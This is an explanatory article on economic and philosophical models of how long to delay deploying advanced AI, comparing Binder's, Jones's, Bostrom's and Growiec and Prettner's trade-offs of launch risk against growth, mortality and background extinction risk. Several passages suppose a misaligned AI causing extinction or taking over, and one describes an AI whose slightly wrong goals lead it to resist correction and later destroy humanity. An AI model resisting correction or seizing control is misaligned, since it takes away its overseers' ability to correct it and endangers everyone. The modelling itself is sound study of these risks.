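# Economic models of the optimal length of delay before advanced AI

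## The question and the quantities the models use

Economists and philosophers use formal models to try to calculate how long a society should wait before deploying AI systems that outperform people at most or all tasks. In these models, a later deployment is less likely to end in disaster if safety research continues during the wait, but waiting also postpones the faster growth, cures for diseases and protection against other dangers that a successful deployment might bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the choice to a patient deciding when to have a risky operation.

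*Launch* is the moment at which developers deploy advanced AI at scale, and *delay* is the time a decision-maker chooses to wait before launch. A *pause* is a delay during which developers stop work on new capabilities or hold back a system they already have. *Launch risk*, written p, is the probability that launch causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe, and p0 is its value if launch happens today. The decision-maker must choose a launch date, knowing that p falls with time but that waiting also has drawbacks.

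Treating launch as a single event is a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) grants that real deployment may be gradual and scattered, but expects the main considerations to carry over. They may not carry over completely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a response to 2026 proposals for slowing frontier AI, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a rise in capability that takes eighteen months at full speed and is dangerous throughout. Gan therefore has to work out at what point in the rise to wait, as well as for how long.

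### What a year of waiting costs

The models use three different prices for a year of delay, and most of them include only one or two.

Economists tend to start with forgone growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) gives AI what he calls the benefit of the doubt and supposes that it could raise annual growth in consumption per person to 10 percent, compared with the US average of about 2 percent over the past 150 years. At those rates, a one-year delay leaves people with nearly 8 percent less consumption at every later date, for as long as the fast growth would have lasted. How much this loss matters depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to someone who already has plenty, because most of the loss would fall on people who are very rich by present standards.

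Bostrom measures the harm of delay in deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He assumes that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would produce rejuvenation medicine good enough to cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy twenty-year-old. This is a strong assumption, and a year of delay would cause fewer deaths if the medicine came slowly or could have come without superintelligence.

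The remaining drawback of delay is longer exposure to other dangers. While the world waits, it could still destroy itself with nuclear or biological weapons, which a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented. Dangers like these are a *state risk*, which builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition, whereas launch risk is a *transition risk*, which comes from moving to a new condition. Gan makes the same distinction within AI development. In his model, a slower climb in capability means more months spent alongside dangerous systems, but the danger from each step up (the "step hazard") does not depend on speed.

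### Hazard, discounting and risk aversion

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and the total is higher than the probability that the event happens in that period. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

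Two hazards recur in the timing models. *Background extinction risk*, h, is the yearly hazard that something other than the AI launch destroys humanity. If h were 0.1 percent, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 9.5 percent. *Background mortality*, m0, is the yearly hazard that a person dies in a world without advanced AI. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, because a constant hazard of that size gives an average of 40 more years of life, roughly what people alive today can expect. He sets m1, the yearly hazard of death after a successful launch, at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent.

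With these illustrative numbers, a year of waiting does 25 times as much harm through individual deaths as through extinction risk, so a model's results depend heavily on which hazard it includes. The 2.5 percent hazard is also too high for the next few years. Sixty-two million people die each year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. A constant hazard spreads deaths evenly across ages, so it predicts roughly three times as many deaths in the next few years as will occur and makes a short wait look more harmful than it is.

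Modellers usually assume that launch risk follows an *exponential decline*, meaning that each year of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The formula is p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt), where t is the number of years waited and r is the *rate of safety progress*. If risk falls by 10 percent each year, then r = −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105, and risk halves about every six and a half years. Modellers like this form because it is easy to solve, but there is little evidence that safety research behaves this way. Bostrom drops it in his more elaborate models, where progress speeds up and then slows down.

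The *pure time discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. At 3 percent, a benefit ten years away counts for about 74 percent of the same benefit today. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, puts the rates that the American and British governments use at roughly 2 to 4 percent, and notes that longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, generally prefer less than 1 percent. Lowering the rate from 3 to 1 percent triples the value today of a benefit of one unit a year forever, from about 33 units to 100.

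People often discount the future because they may not live to see it. A model with a mortality hazard already includes that risk, so Bostrom limits ρ to pure impatience to avoid counting it twice. Houlden points out that the discount rate in Jones's simplest model could equally be read as the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. The two are mathematically equivalent because both reduce later benefits by a constant proportion per year.

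*Diminishing marginal utility* means that an extra unit of something is worth less to a person who already has more of it. *Relative risk aversion*, γ, measures how fast that value drops. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. γ also describes attitudes to gambles, because a person who places little value on further gains will not stake much to get them.

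Jones applies γ to consumption and tries values of 1, 2 and 3. Bostrom applies it to years of life, discounted and adjusted for quality, and takes his middle value of 0.26 from studies of how people value longer lives. The two scales are not comparable, and even a γ of 0.26 implies some caution. Suppose a bet would either double a person's remaining life or end it at once. Somebody with a γ of 0.26 over years of life, without discounting or quality adjustment, would refuse the bet at even odds and would want about a 60 percent chance of winning.

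The models use these quantities to work out what a *social planner* would choose. This is an imagined decision-maker who controls timing and maximises a stated measure of welfare. A planner who gave equal weight to the death of every living person would treat one percentage point of launch risk as about 80 million expected deaths. A planner who also cared about people not yet born would put the loss far higher. Houlden calls a choice "optimal" if such a planner would make it at a given discount rate. Nobody actually has this control over timing, and Bostrom warns that real attempts at a pause could backfire, for instance by moving development to less careful countries. He declines to draw policy prescriptions from his results alone.

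### Four questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether to launch advanced AI at all. Bostrom compares 1,400 expected years of life after a successful launch with 40 years without a launch, and finds that launching gives people alive today a longer expected life if launch risk is below about 97 percent. This comparison leaves out the option of delay, so someone who accepts the 97 percent figure may still think it much better to wait ten years than to launch now.

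**When to launch.** In the timing question proper, the decision-maker can choose any launch date, and launch risk falls during the wait. Waiting can be the best choice even when launching today would be better than never launching.

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run AI, then switches it off and keeps the gains. AI speeds up growth while it runs, but each year of running carries a chance of extinction, which he sets at 1 percent in one example. At that rate, the total risk over ten years is about 9.5 percent. Nothing in the model makes AI safer as time passes, so there is no reason to wait before starting. Jones's running times should not be confused with recommended delays, since a shorter run is more cautious and a shorter delay is usually less so.

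In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what share of income should go towards making it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. How much society should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Spending that speeds up safety research also changes the best date, because it raises r.

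### The rule for when to stop waiting

In every timing model, it is optimal to wait as long as the risk reduction from one more year is worth more than what is lost by waiting, and to launch when the two are equal.

Suppose a year of safety work would cut launch risk from 20 to 17 percent, and a year's delay would reduce the value of a successful launch by 1 percent. The chance of success would rise from 80 to 83 percent, increasing the expected value of launching by almost 4 percent. That is more than the 1 percent lost to delay, so waiting is worthwhile. Now suppose risk has already fallen to 4 percent and another year would cut it to 3.4 percent. That year would remove the same share of the remaining risk (15 percent), but the chance of success would rise only from 96 to 96.6 percent, a gain of about 0.6 percent. That is less than the 1 percent lost to delay, so it is better to launch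 now.

The *risk threshold*, p*, lies between those two cases and is the launch risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile. The best delay is the time it takes for the risk to fall to this threshold. If today's risk is already below it, the best delay is zero. If safety research does not reduce the risk, waiting has no benefit, and the only choice is whether to launch at all. Gan states the rule for a single month of delay, which is worthwhile when the knowledge gained removes more future hazard than the wait adds. Gan identifies this as the condition in Bostrom's model and in earlier work.

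Looking one year ahead is enough only if the gains from waiting keep shrinking relative to the losses. Bostrom expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the actual system to study, so a year of waiting that achieves little could be followed by one that achieves a lot. In that case, the decision-maker has to compare whole schedules. Modellers have run into the same problem. In August 2025, Houlden posted a correction to a table of optimal pauses because the code had found local optima and missed better options.

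### A running example

One schedule of risk is useful for comparing the models. Launch today would carry a risk of 50 percent, and the risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, so p0 = 0.5 and r = 0.105. (A fall of ten percentage *points* a year would be quite different, and would bring the risk to zero in five years.)

| Years waited | Launch risk (percent) | Fall over the following year (percentage points) |
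|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 45.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Neither the 50 percent starting risk nor the 10 percent rate of decline is an estimate. Jones's paper on safety spending cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer for existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Gan uses a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control if development goes at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent starting risk is between these figures and high enough for waiting to have some benefit. There is less evidence for the rate of decline because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

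The risk in this schedule never reaches zero and is still about half a percent after 44 years, so a policy of waiting until AI is safe does not specify when to stop waiting. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and under the marginal rule that depends on how much is lost by waiting another year.

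## Waiting when the only cost is another way to go extinct

Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being and give future people the same weight as people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that on this view every second of delay in developing advanced technology is a huge loss, but that utilitarians should accept very long delays to make extinction slightly less likely.

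He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If minds could run on computers powered by those stars, the figure would be about 10^29 per second.

A delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would lose, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a civilisation spread across the stars could last a billion years, each year of delay would lose a billionth of its value, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. The number of lives lost per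 second does not affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally.

Waiting also means losing some distant galaxies, which move out of reach as the universe expands. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts this loss at about one part in five billion a year. If that were the only loss from delay, it would be worth waiting up to 50 million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

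The exchange rate between risk and delay depends heavily on not discounting the future. With a constant pure time discount rate of 1 percent a year, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. The exchange rate also assumes that humanity survives the wait. If the background extinction risk, h, is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has almost no chance of surviving even 10,000 years, let alone 10 million. Each year of waiting then reduces the expected value of the future by a thousandth through extinction risk, about a million times the loss from starting a year later. A planner who gives full weight to future people can therefore ignore the loss from starting late and choose the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival.

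### Binder's model

Damon Binder published a model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom calls the model "minimalist" in his 2026 review of earlier work. He had meant to do a similar analysis himself, but in the online forum version of the 2026 paper he says he left the question of which date minimises existential risk for later work that "might never get done".

In Binder's model, humanity can launch a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned (its goals fit with human interests), humanity achieves its full potential and faces no more danger. If it is misaligned, humanity goes extinct. The planner aims only to maximise the chance of the good outcome. All good outcomes count as equally good, and nothing that happens before launch matters in itself.

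To reach the good outcome by launching after t years, humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. The probability of doing both is

V(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − p(t))

The first factor shrinks as the wait gets longer, and the second grows as safety research reduces launch risk. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best date:

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h

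The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch from waiting a little longer. The right side is the chance of extinction from other causes in that time.

If launch risk declines exponentially, then −p′ = rp, and the condition becomes rp = h(1 − p). Solving for p gives the risk threshold:

**p\* = h / (h + r)**

The best delay is ln(p0/p\*) / r years, the time it takes launch risk to fall from p0 to this threshold, p\*. The threshold does not depend on p0, so someone who thinks AI is very dangerous today should launch at the same level of risk as an optimist, only later.

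### Solving the running example

In Binder's illustration, launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year. The threshold is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9 percent. Launch risk takes about 38 years to fall from 50 percent to that level. If the background risk, h, is 1 percent a year instead, the threshold rises to about 8.7 percent and the best delay falls to about 17 years.

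| Years waited | Launch risk (percent) | Chance of a good outcome, h = 0.1 percent | Chance of a good outcome, h = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| 17 | 8.3 | 90.1 | 77.3 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| 38 | 0.9 | 95.4 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 94.9 | 60.5 |

In the safer world, the chance of a good outcome barely changes between year 30 and year 50. Missing the best date, year 38, by a decade lowers it by about half a percentage point, while launching in year 10 lowers it by nearly 14 points. Launching late does more harm in the more dangerous world, where waiting 38 years because someone had underestimated h would reduce the chance of a good outcome from 77 to 68 percent.

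Halving the starting risk, p0, shortens the best delay by only about six and a half years, the time it takes risk to halve. When h is 0.1 percent, the best delay is still about 22 years with a starting risk of 10 percent and about 16 years with 5 percent.

The rate of safety progress matters much more. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the best delay would be about eight years if risk fell by half each year. If risk fell by 1 percent of its value each year, the best delay would be about 170 years, with launch at a risk of 9 percent. If it fell by 0.1 percent a year, the threshold for launching would be 50 percent, so the planner should launch at once. Slower progress can therefore lengthen the best delay or remove the case for waiting.

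Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The threshold in his own illustration is just under 1 percent, but small changes to the assumptions raise it. It rises to 2.8 percent if the background risk, h, is 0.3 percent a year, and to roughly the same level if h stays at 0.1 percent but safety progress slows to 3 percent a year.

Binder finds that if background risk never falls below some fixed positive level, it is always right to launch eventually, however dangerous the system and however safety progresses over time, because waiting forever means certain extinction. Even if safety research eventually removed all launch risk, waiting would be worthwhile only if surviving the delay were at least as likely as surviving a launch today. With p0 at 50 percent, the wait can therefore be at most about 690 years when h is 0.1 percent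 and 69 years when h is 1 percent.

### Actors who care mainly about their own survival

A government can fall or lose a war without humanity going extinct. Binder points out that actors who care mainly about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, will replace h with a higher number and accept a larger launch risk. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of 8.7 percent, though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 0.9 percent.

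Binder concludes that sharing safety techniques could sometimes increase existential risk. A technique might make launch safe enough to tempt a selfish actor while leaving it too dangerous from humanity's point of view. He calls this risk compensation, by analogy with people who take more risks when they feel better protected.

With a single developer, the model does not support this. A selfish developer who received the technique would launch sooner, but at a risk no higher than it would have accepted anyway. Sharing does harm only if the selfish developer has a more careful rival. Suppose a careful developer's system carries a risk of 2 percent, a selfish developer's carries 20 percent, and both risks fall by 10 percent a year. The careful developer will launch when its risk reaches 0.9 percent, in about seven years, shortly before the selfish one would launch at 8.7 percent. If the careful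 developer shares a technique that cuts its rival's risk to 8 percent, the rival launches immediately and humanity faces an 8 percent risk. Keeping the technique secret would have been safer here, but with slightly different starting numbers the selfish developer would launch first anyway, and sharing would help.

### Is background risk constant?

Binder's figure of 0.1 percent a year is an illustration. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Ord's estimates to add together the risks that accumulate over time, such as those from asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, and gets a total of only about 0.003 percent a year. With that value for h, the threshold in the running example would be about 0.03 percent and the best delay about 71 years. McAleese thinks humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk if these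 were the only other dangers.

New technologies are a larger threat. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, not counting AI, add up to a risk of about 8 percent this century. Spread evenly, that is close to 0.1 percent a year, so Binder's number is reasonable if one accepts Ord's. But these are one author's judgements about technologies that mostly do not exist yet, and the risk may not be spread evenly. McAleese treats these dangers as step risks that arrive with particular inventions, so delaying AI by a year adds to the danger only if it gives one of those inventions time to arrive before AI.

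*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which models the effects of pausing science, assumes that the danger begins at a set future date. Its main conclusions are fairly robust to that date. If the dangerous period begins in 15 years instead of next year, society can accept a yearly danger about 17 percent higher. The best launch date in Binder's model is more sensitive to when the danger begins. Suppose that in the running example h is 0.003 percent until other technologies become dangerous, and 1 percent afterwards. If the danger begins in year 30, the planner should launch that year, when launch risk is 2.1 percent. If it begins in year 20, the planner should launch then, at a risk of 6.1 percent. If it begins in year 10, launch risk is still 17.4 percent, and the planner should wait seven more years.

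The planner may also be able to change h. McAleese discusses launching superintelligence before other dangerous technologies so that it can help humanity handle them, but notes that this leaves less time for safety research. He prefers to slow the other technologies too, which would lower h and make a longer wait for AI less dangerous. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that moving slowly can mean spending longer at each dangerous stage, so slower technology may not make humanity safer overall.

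### Does safety keep improving?

With exponential decline, launch risk can get as close to zero as the planner likes. Suppose instead that 5 percentage points of the initial 50 percent risk can never be removed, and that the other 45 fall by 10 percent a year. With h at 0.1 percent, the best delay is then about 37 years, almost the same as before, but launch risk is 5.9 percent instead of 0.9 percent. A government committed to waiting until risk fell below 1 percent would never launch. The model therefore supports a rule based on the rate of progress more than a fixed safety standard. If progress in the running example stopped after ten years, the planner should launch then, at 17.4 percent risk, because waiting longer would gain nothing.

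McAleese instead guesses that launch risk was about 50 percent in 2022 and that each year of research would lower it by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first, which would slow progress, but he also expects more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as the first superintelligence gets closer. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, and describes his estimates as very uncertain.

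If safety research progresses linearly, Binder's condition implies that humanity should wait the full 50 years when the background risk h is 1 percent or less, and launch immediately when it is 2 percent or more. With exponential progress, the same increase from 1 to 2 percent would shorten the wait only from about 17 years to about 11. Someone who is sure of p0 and h can therefore still be badly wrong about the launch date if they assume the wrong curve for safety research.

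### Does launch settle everything?

In Binder's model, a successful launch ends all danger. Harris's *Summary*, which describes a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains why this kind of assumption matters. Thorstad argues that preventing one catastrophe is worth less if others are likely to follow, so the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when overall risk is low.

Binder's model can allow for this. Suppose some yearly extinction risk k remains after a good launch, and the planner maximises humanity's expected years of survival, counting years before and after launch equally. The threshold becomes (h − k) / (h + r). If superintelligence removed only half of a 0.1 percent background risk, the threshold would fall to about 0.5 percent and the best delay would rise from 38 to about 44 years. If it removed none of the background risk, this planner would have no reason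 to launch.

The model also treats a misaligned launch as a total loss. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. If AI systems replaced humanity and lived lives worth half as much as human lives, a total utilitarian would count the takeover as half of a total loss. The threshold would double to 1.9 percent, and the best delay would be about 31 years. Nobody knows whether such systems' lives would have any value, and many people would reject the comparison even if they did.

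### The people who die during the wait

At the current rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during a 38-year delay. Binder's planner gives these deaths no weight, because they do not affect humanity's chance of reaching a good future. Near the end of the wait, another year of research lowers launch risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would avert roughly 8 million expected deaths in a population of today's size. About 62 million people would die during that year, and a successful launch might have saved many of them.

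A total utilitarian can defend the extra year by pointing to the much larger number of people who might live later, but someone who counts only the interests of people who already exist cannot. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such a person would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and so would put more emphasis on speed.

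## Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

Binder's planner gives no weight to living standards before or after launch. Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, built his models around them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), he calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, small changes in the assumptions can move the acceptable risk of extinction from one in three to zero. In some versions of the other model, the acceptable risk is far higher.

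### Choosing when to switch AI off

In Jones's simpler model, the planner chooses T, the number of years to run AI before switching it off for good. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of running carries a chance δ of killing everyone. T measures how long the AI runs rather than how long the planner waits before starting it, so a longer T means more exposure to danger.

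Jones simplifies the model by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or everyone enjoys the final level of consumption forever. He therefore calls T the "intensity" of AI use. It can be thought of as years of use, according to the notes on his 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series.

The chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), and consumption grows from c0 to c = c0 · e^(gT). If u(c) is the utility of living at consumption c, and death has a utility of zero, the planner maximises e^(−δT) · u(c). Running the AI for one more year puts a fraction δ of that utility at risk, a loss of δ · u(c). It also raises consumption by g · c, which is worth g · c · u′(c). The planner should stop when the loss equals the gain:

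**u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ**

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing utility by u′(c) converts it to money, and dividing that by c converts it to years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate do not appear in the rule because they multiply the loss and the gain equally.

Jones uses American data to estimate the current value of a year of life. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. Because six is less than 10, the planner should start the AI and run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

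How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion over consumption, γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, and the value of a life-year rises very slowly as people get richer. For that value to go from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

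When γ is 2, the value of a life-year is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, an increase of 57 percent. That takes ln(1.57)/0.1, or 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. The time and the risk both match Jones's paper.

| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of running AI | Total extinction risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33 |
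| 2 | 57 percent | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 percent | 2.4 | 2 |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never start the AI, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent. Below it, a planner with log utility would run the AI for 40 years at a risk of 1 percent, but for less than 7 years at 1.5 percent. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real figure this precisely.

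A lower yearly risk from AI can also lead a planner with log utility to accept a higher total risk. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the best choice is to run the AI for 140 years, with a total risk of 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the best run lengthens enough that the total risk approaches 63 percent. A planner with a γ of 2 never accepts a total risk above about 5.5 percent, because by that point people are so rich that further growth does little for them.

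### Rich and poor

The rule sets a level of consumption at which to stop, so people who start further below it should want to run the AI for longer. With a γ of 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk, that level is 1.57 times the American average. Someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to start it. This assumes that AI would raise everyone's consumption at the same rate. A poor person who expected most of the gains to go elsewhere would have less reason to accept the risk.

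People with the same income may also differ in γ. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If γ is 1 for them and 2 for everyone else, they would want to run AI for almost nine times as long as the public would.

### Why unlimited growth justifies so little risk

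In Jones's richer model, the planner either launches AI permanently or never does, and launching it carries a one-time risk of extinction, p. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity.

Launching is worthwhile if (1 − p) times the total welfare with AI is greater than the total welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. Like Bostrom's 97 percent, this figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it is not the risk threshold p\*.

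| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

*Highest acceptable extinction risk at launch, in percent.*

With a γ of 2, a planner would accept only a 7.1 percent risk in exchange for infinite consumption, because utility is bounded when γ is above 1. It approaches a ceiling however rich people become. In Jones's calibration with a γ of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so the average American today has a utility of 6 and someone with infinite consumption would have 7.

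If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, moving to the ceiling would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would also carry people towards the ceiling, only more slowly, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year would carry them towards it quickly enough to justify a risk of 4.9 percent.

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach it. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

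Some evidence supports such values, but it comes from studies of individual behavior, a very different setting. Growiec and Prettner (2026) use these studies to choose a value of 1.5 in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a later paper on the same trade-off. They warn that this one number determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and that nobody knows whether the two are linked. The studies also cannot show what happens to utility at a thousand times today's consumption, where the ceiling matters most.

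### AI that makes people live longer

The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces mortality. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth, this raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both concern whether people are alive, and an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does.

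Most of this result comes from the effect of lower mortality on the discount rate. Future deaths reduce the number of people who enjoy the benefits and future births increase it, so the planner in effect discounts at the pure time discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. In Jones's main case this is 2 percent a year. Halving mortality lowers it to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. For that gain alone, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 25 percent, and the other benefits add only a few percentage points. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the acceptable risk with a γ of 2 would still be about 26 percent.

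Jones also considers giving more weight to the future. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk with a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. With the greater weight on the future, halving mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes a constant stream of utility worth 11 times as much.

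The 91 percent figure depends on how Jones models population. He holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and most of the benefit comes from the extra people. The figure therefore does not show that people who care about the distant future should welcome a 91 percent chance of extinction. Jones argues that the fixed birth rate is not essential, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population then doubles once and stays constant, and a planner who does not discount would accept a lower but still very high risk of up to 50 percent.

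In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) thinks that an AI able to double lifespans would surely change the birth rate too. If the planner adds up everyone's utility, the acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth after launch, and fast enough growth would justify an impossible risk of more than 100 percent. When AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, harsimony gets an acceptable risk of 52 percent. Making the planner risk-averse about population size as well as consumption can lower this to 8 percent. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much a larger population is worth, which economic data cannot settle.

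### Accepting extinction later

In Jones's model, AI can cause extinction only when it launches. Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that works well at first and destroys humanity later, perhaps because its goals are slightly wrong and it resists correction. Their planner compares a world without AI takeover, in which consumption grows 1.75 percent a year, with one in which AI runs the economy and consumption grows 5 to 40 percent a year.

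With zero discounting, this planner never accepts certain extinction, however late, because humanity surviving forever has infinite value and any future that ends has only finite value.

This result holds only if humanity is certain to survive without AI. A constant background extinction risk, h, acts like an increase in the discount rate, so it gives the future without AI a finite value too. With Growiec and Prettner's preferred γ of 1.5, AI growth of 30 percent and an h of 0.1 percent, even a planner with no pure time discounting would accept certain extinction if it were about 7,700 years away.

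Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction, so a higher risk of it makes them more impatient.

With a pure time discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over. At that rate, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28 percent of the value of the future, so the number of people who would have lived in later centuries makes almost no difference. Faster growth is worth about the same amount to this planner, which offsets the loss from extinction.

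The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is also 0.28 percent, because the planner will give up at most 0.28 percent of the discounted future, whether through a small risk now or certain extinction much later. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table of results and the later discussion both give 0.28.) Extinction after 50 years would destroy only about 22 percent of the discounted future, so the planner accepts a probability of about 1.2 percent.

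| Discount rate (percent) | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, γ = 1 | Same, γ = 1.5 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1 | Same, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 267 years | 3,567 years | 87.9 percent | 0.08 percent |
| 1 | 85 years | 613 years | 69.3 percent | 0.22 percent |
| 3 | 42 years | 196 years | 45.4 percent | 0.28 percent |
| 5 | 30 years | 118 years | 33.7 percent | 0.28 percent |

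*All values assume 30 percent growth with AI.*

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk. Their results support this when γ is 1, but when γ is 1.5 the most patient planner accepts the least risk. The results differ because utility is bounded when γ is 1.5. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to that upper bound, and a patient planner does not much mind if this takes a few centuries.

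### Why the two papers differ so much

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion should avoid AI that can fully replace human labour unless it is almost completely safe. With a γ of 2, AI growth of 30 percent and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner accepts an immediate risk of about 0.001 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for Jones's planner with the same γ.

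Most of the gap comes from differences in the value assigned to a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption for every value of γ. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when γ is 1, 430 years when γ is 1.5 and 47,000 years when γ is 2. With average consumption of $40,000, a single year of life would be worth about $17 million in their preferred case (γ = 1.5) and nearly $2 billion in the most cautious one (γ = 2), whereas US agencies value a whole life at around $10 million.

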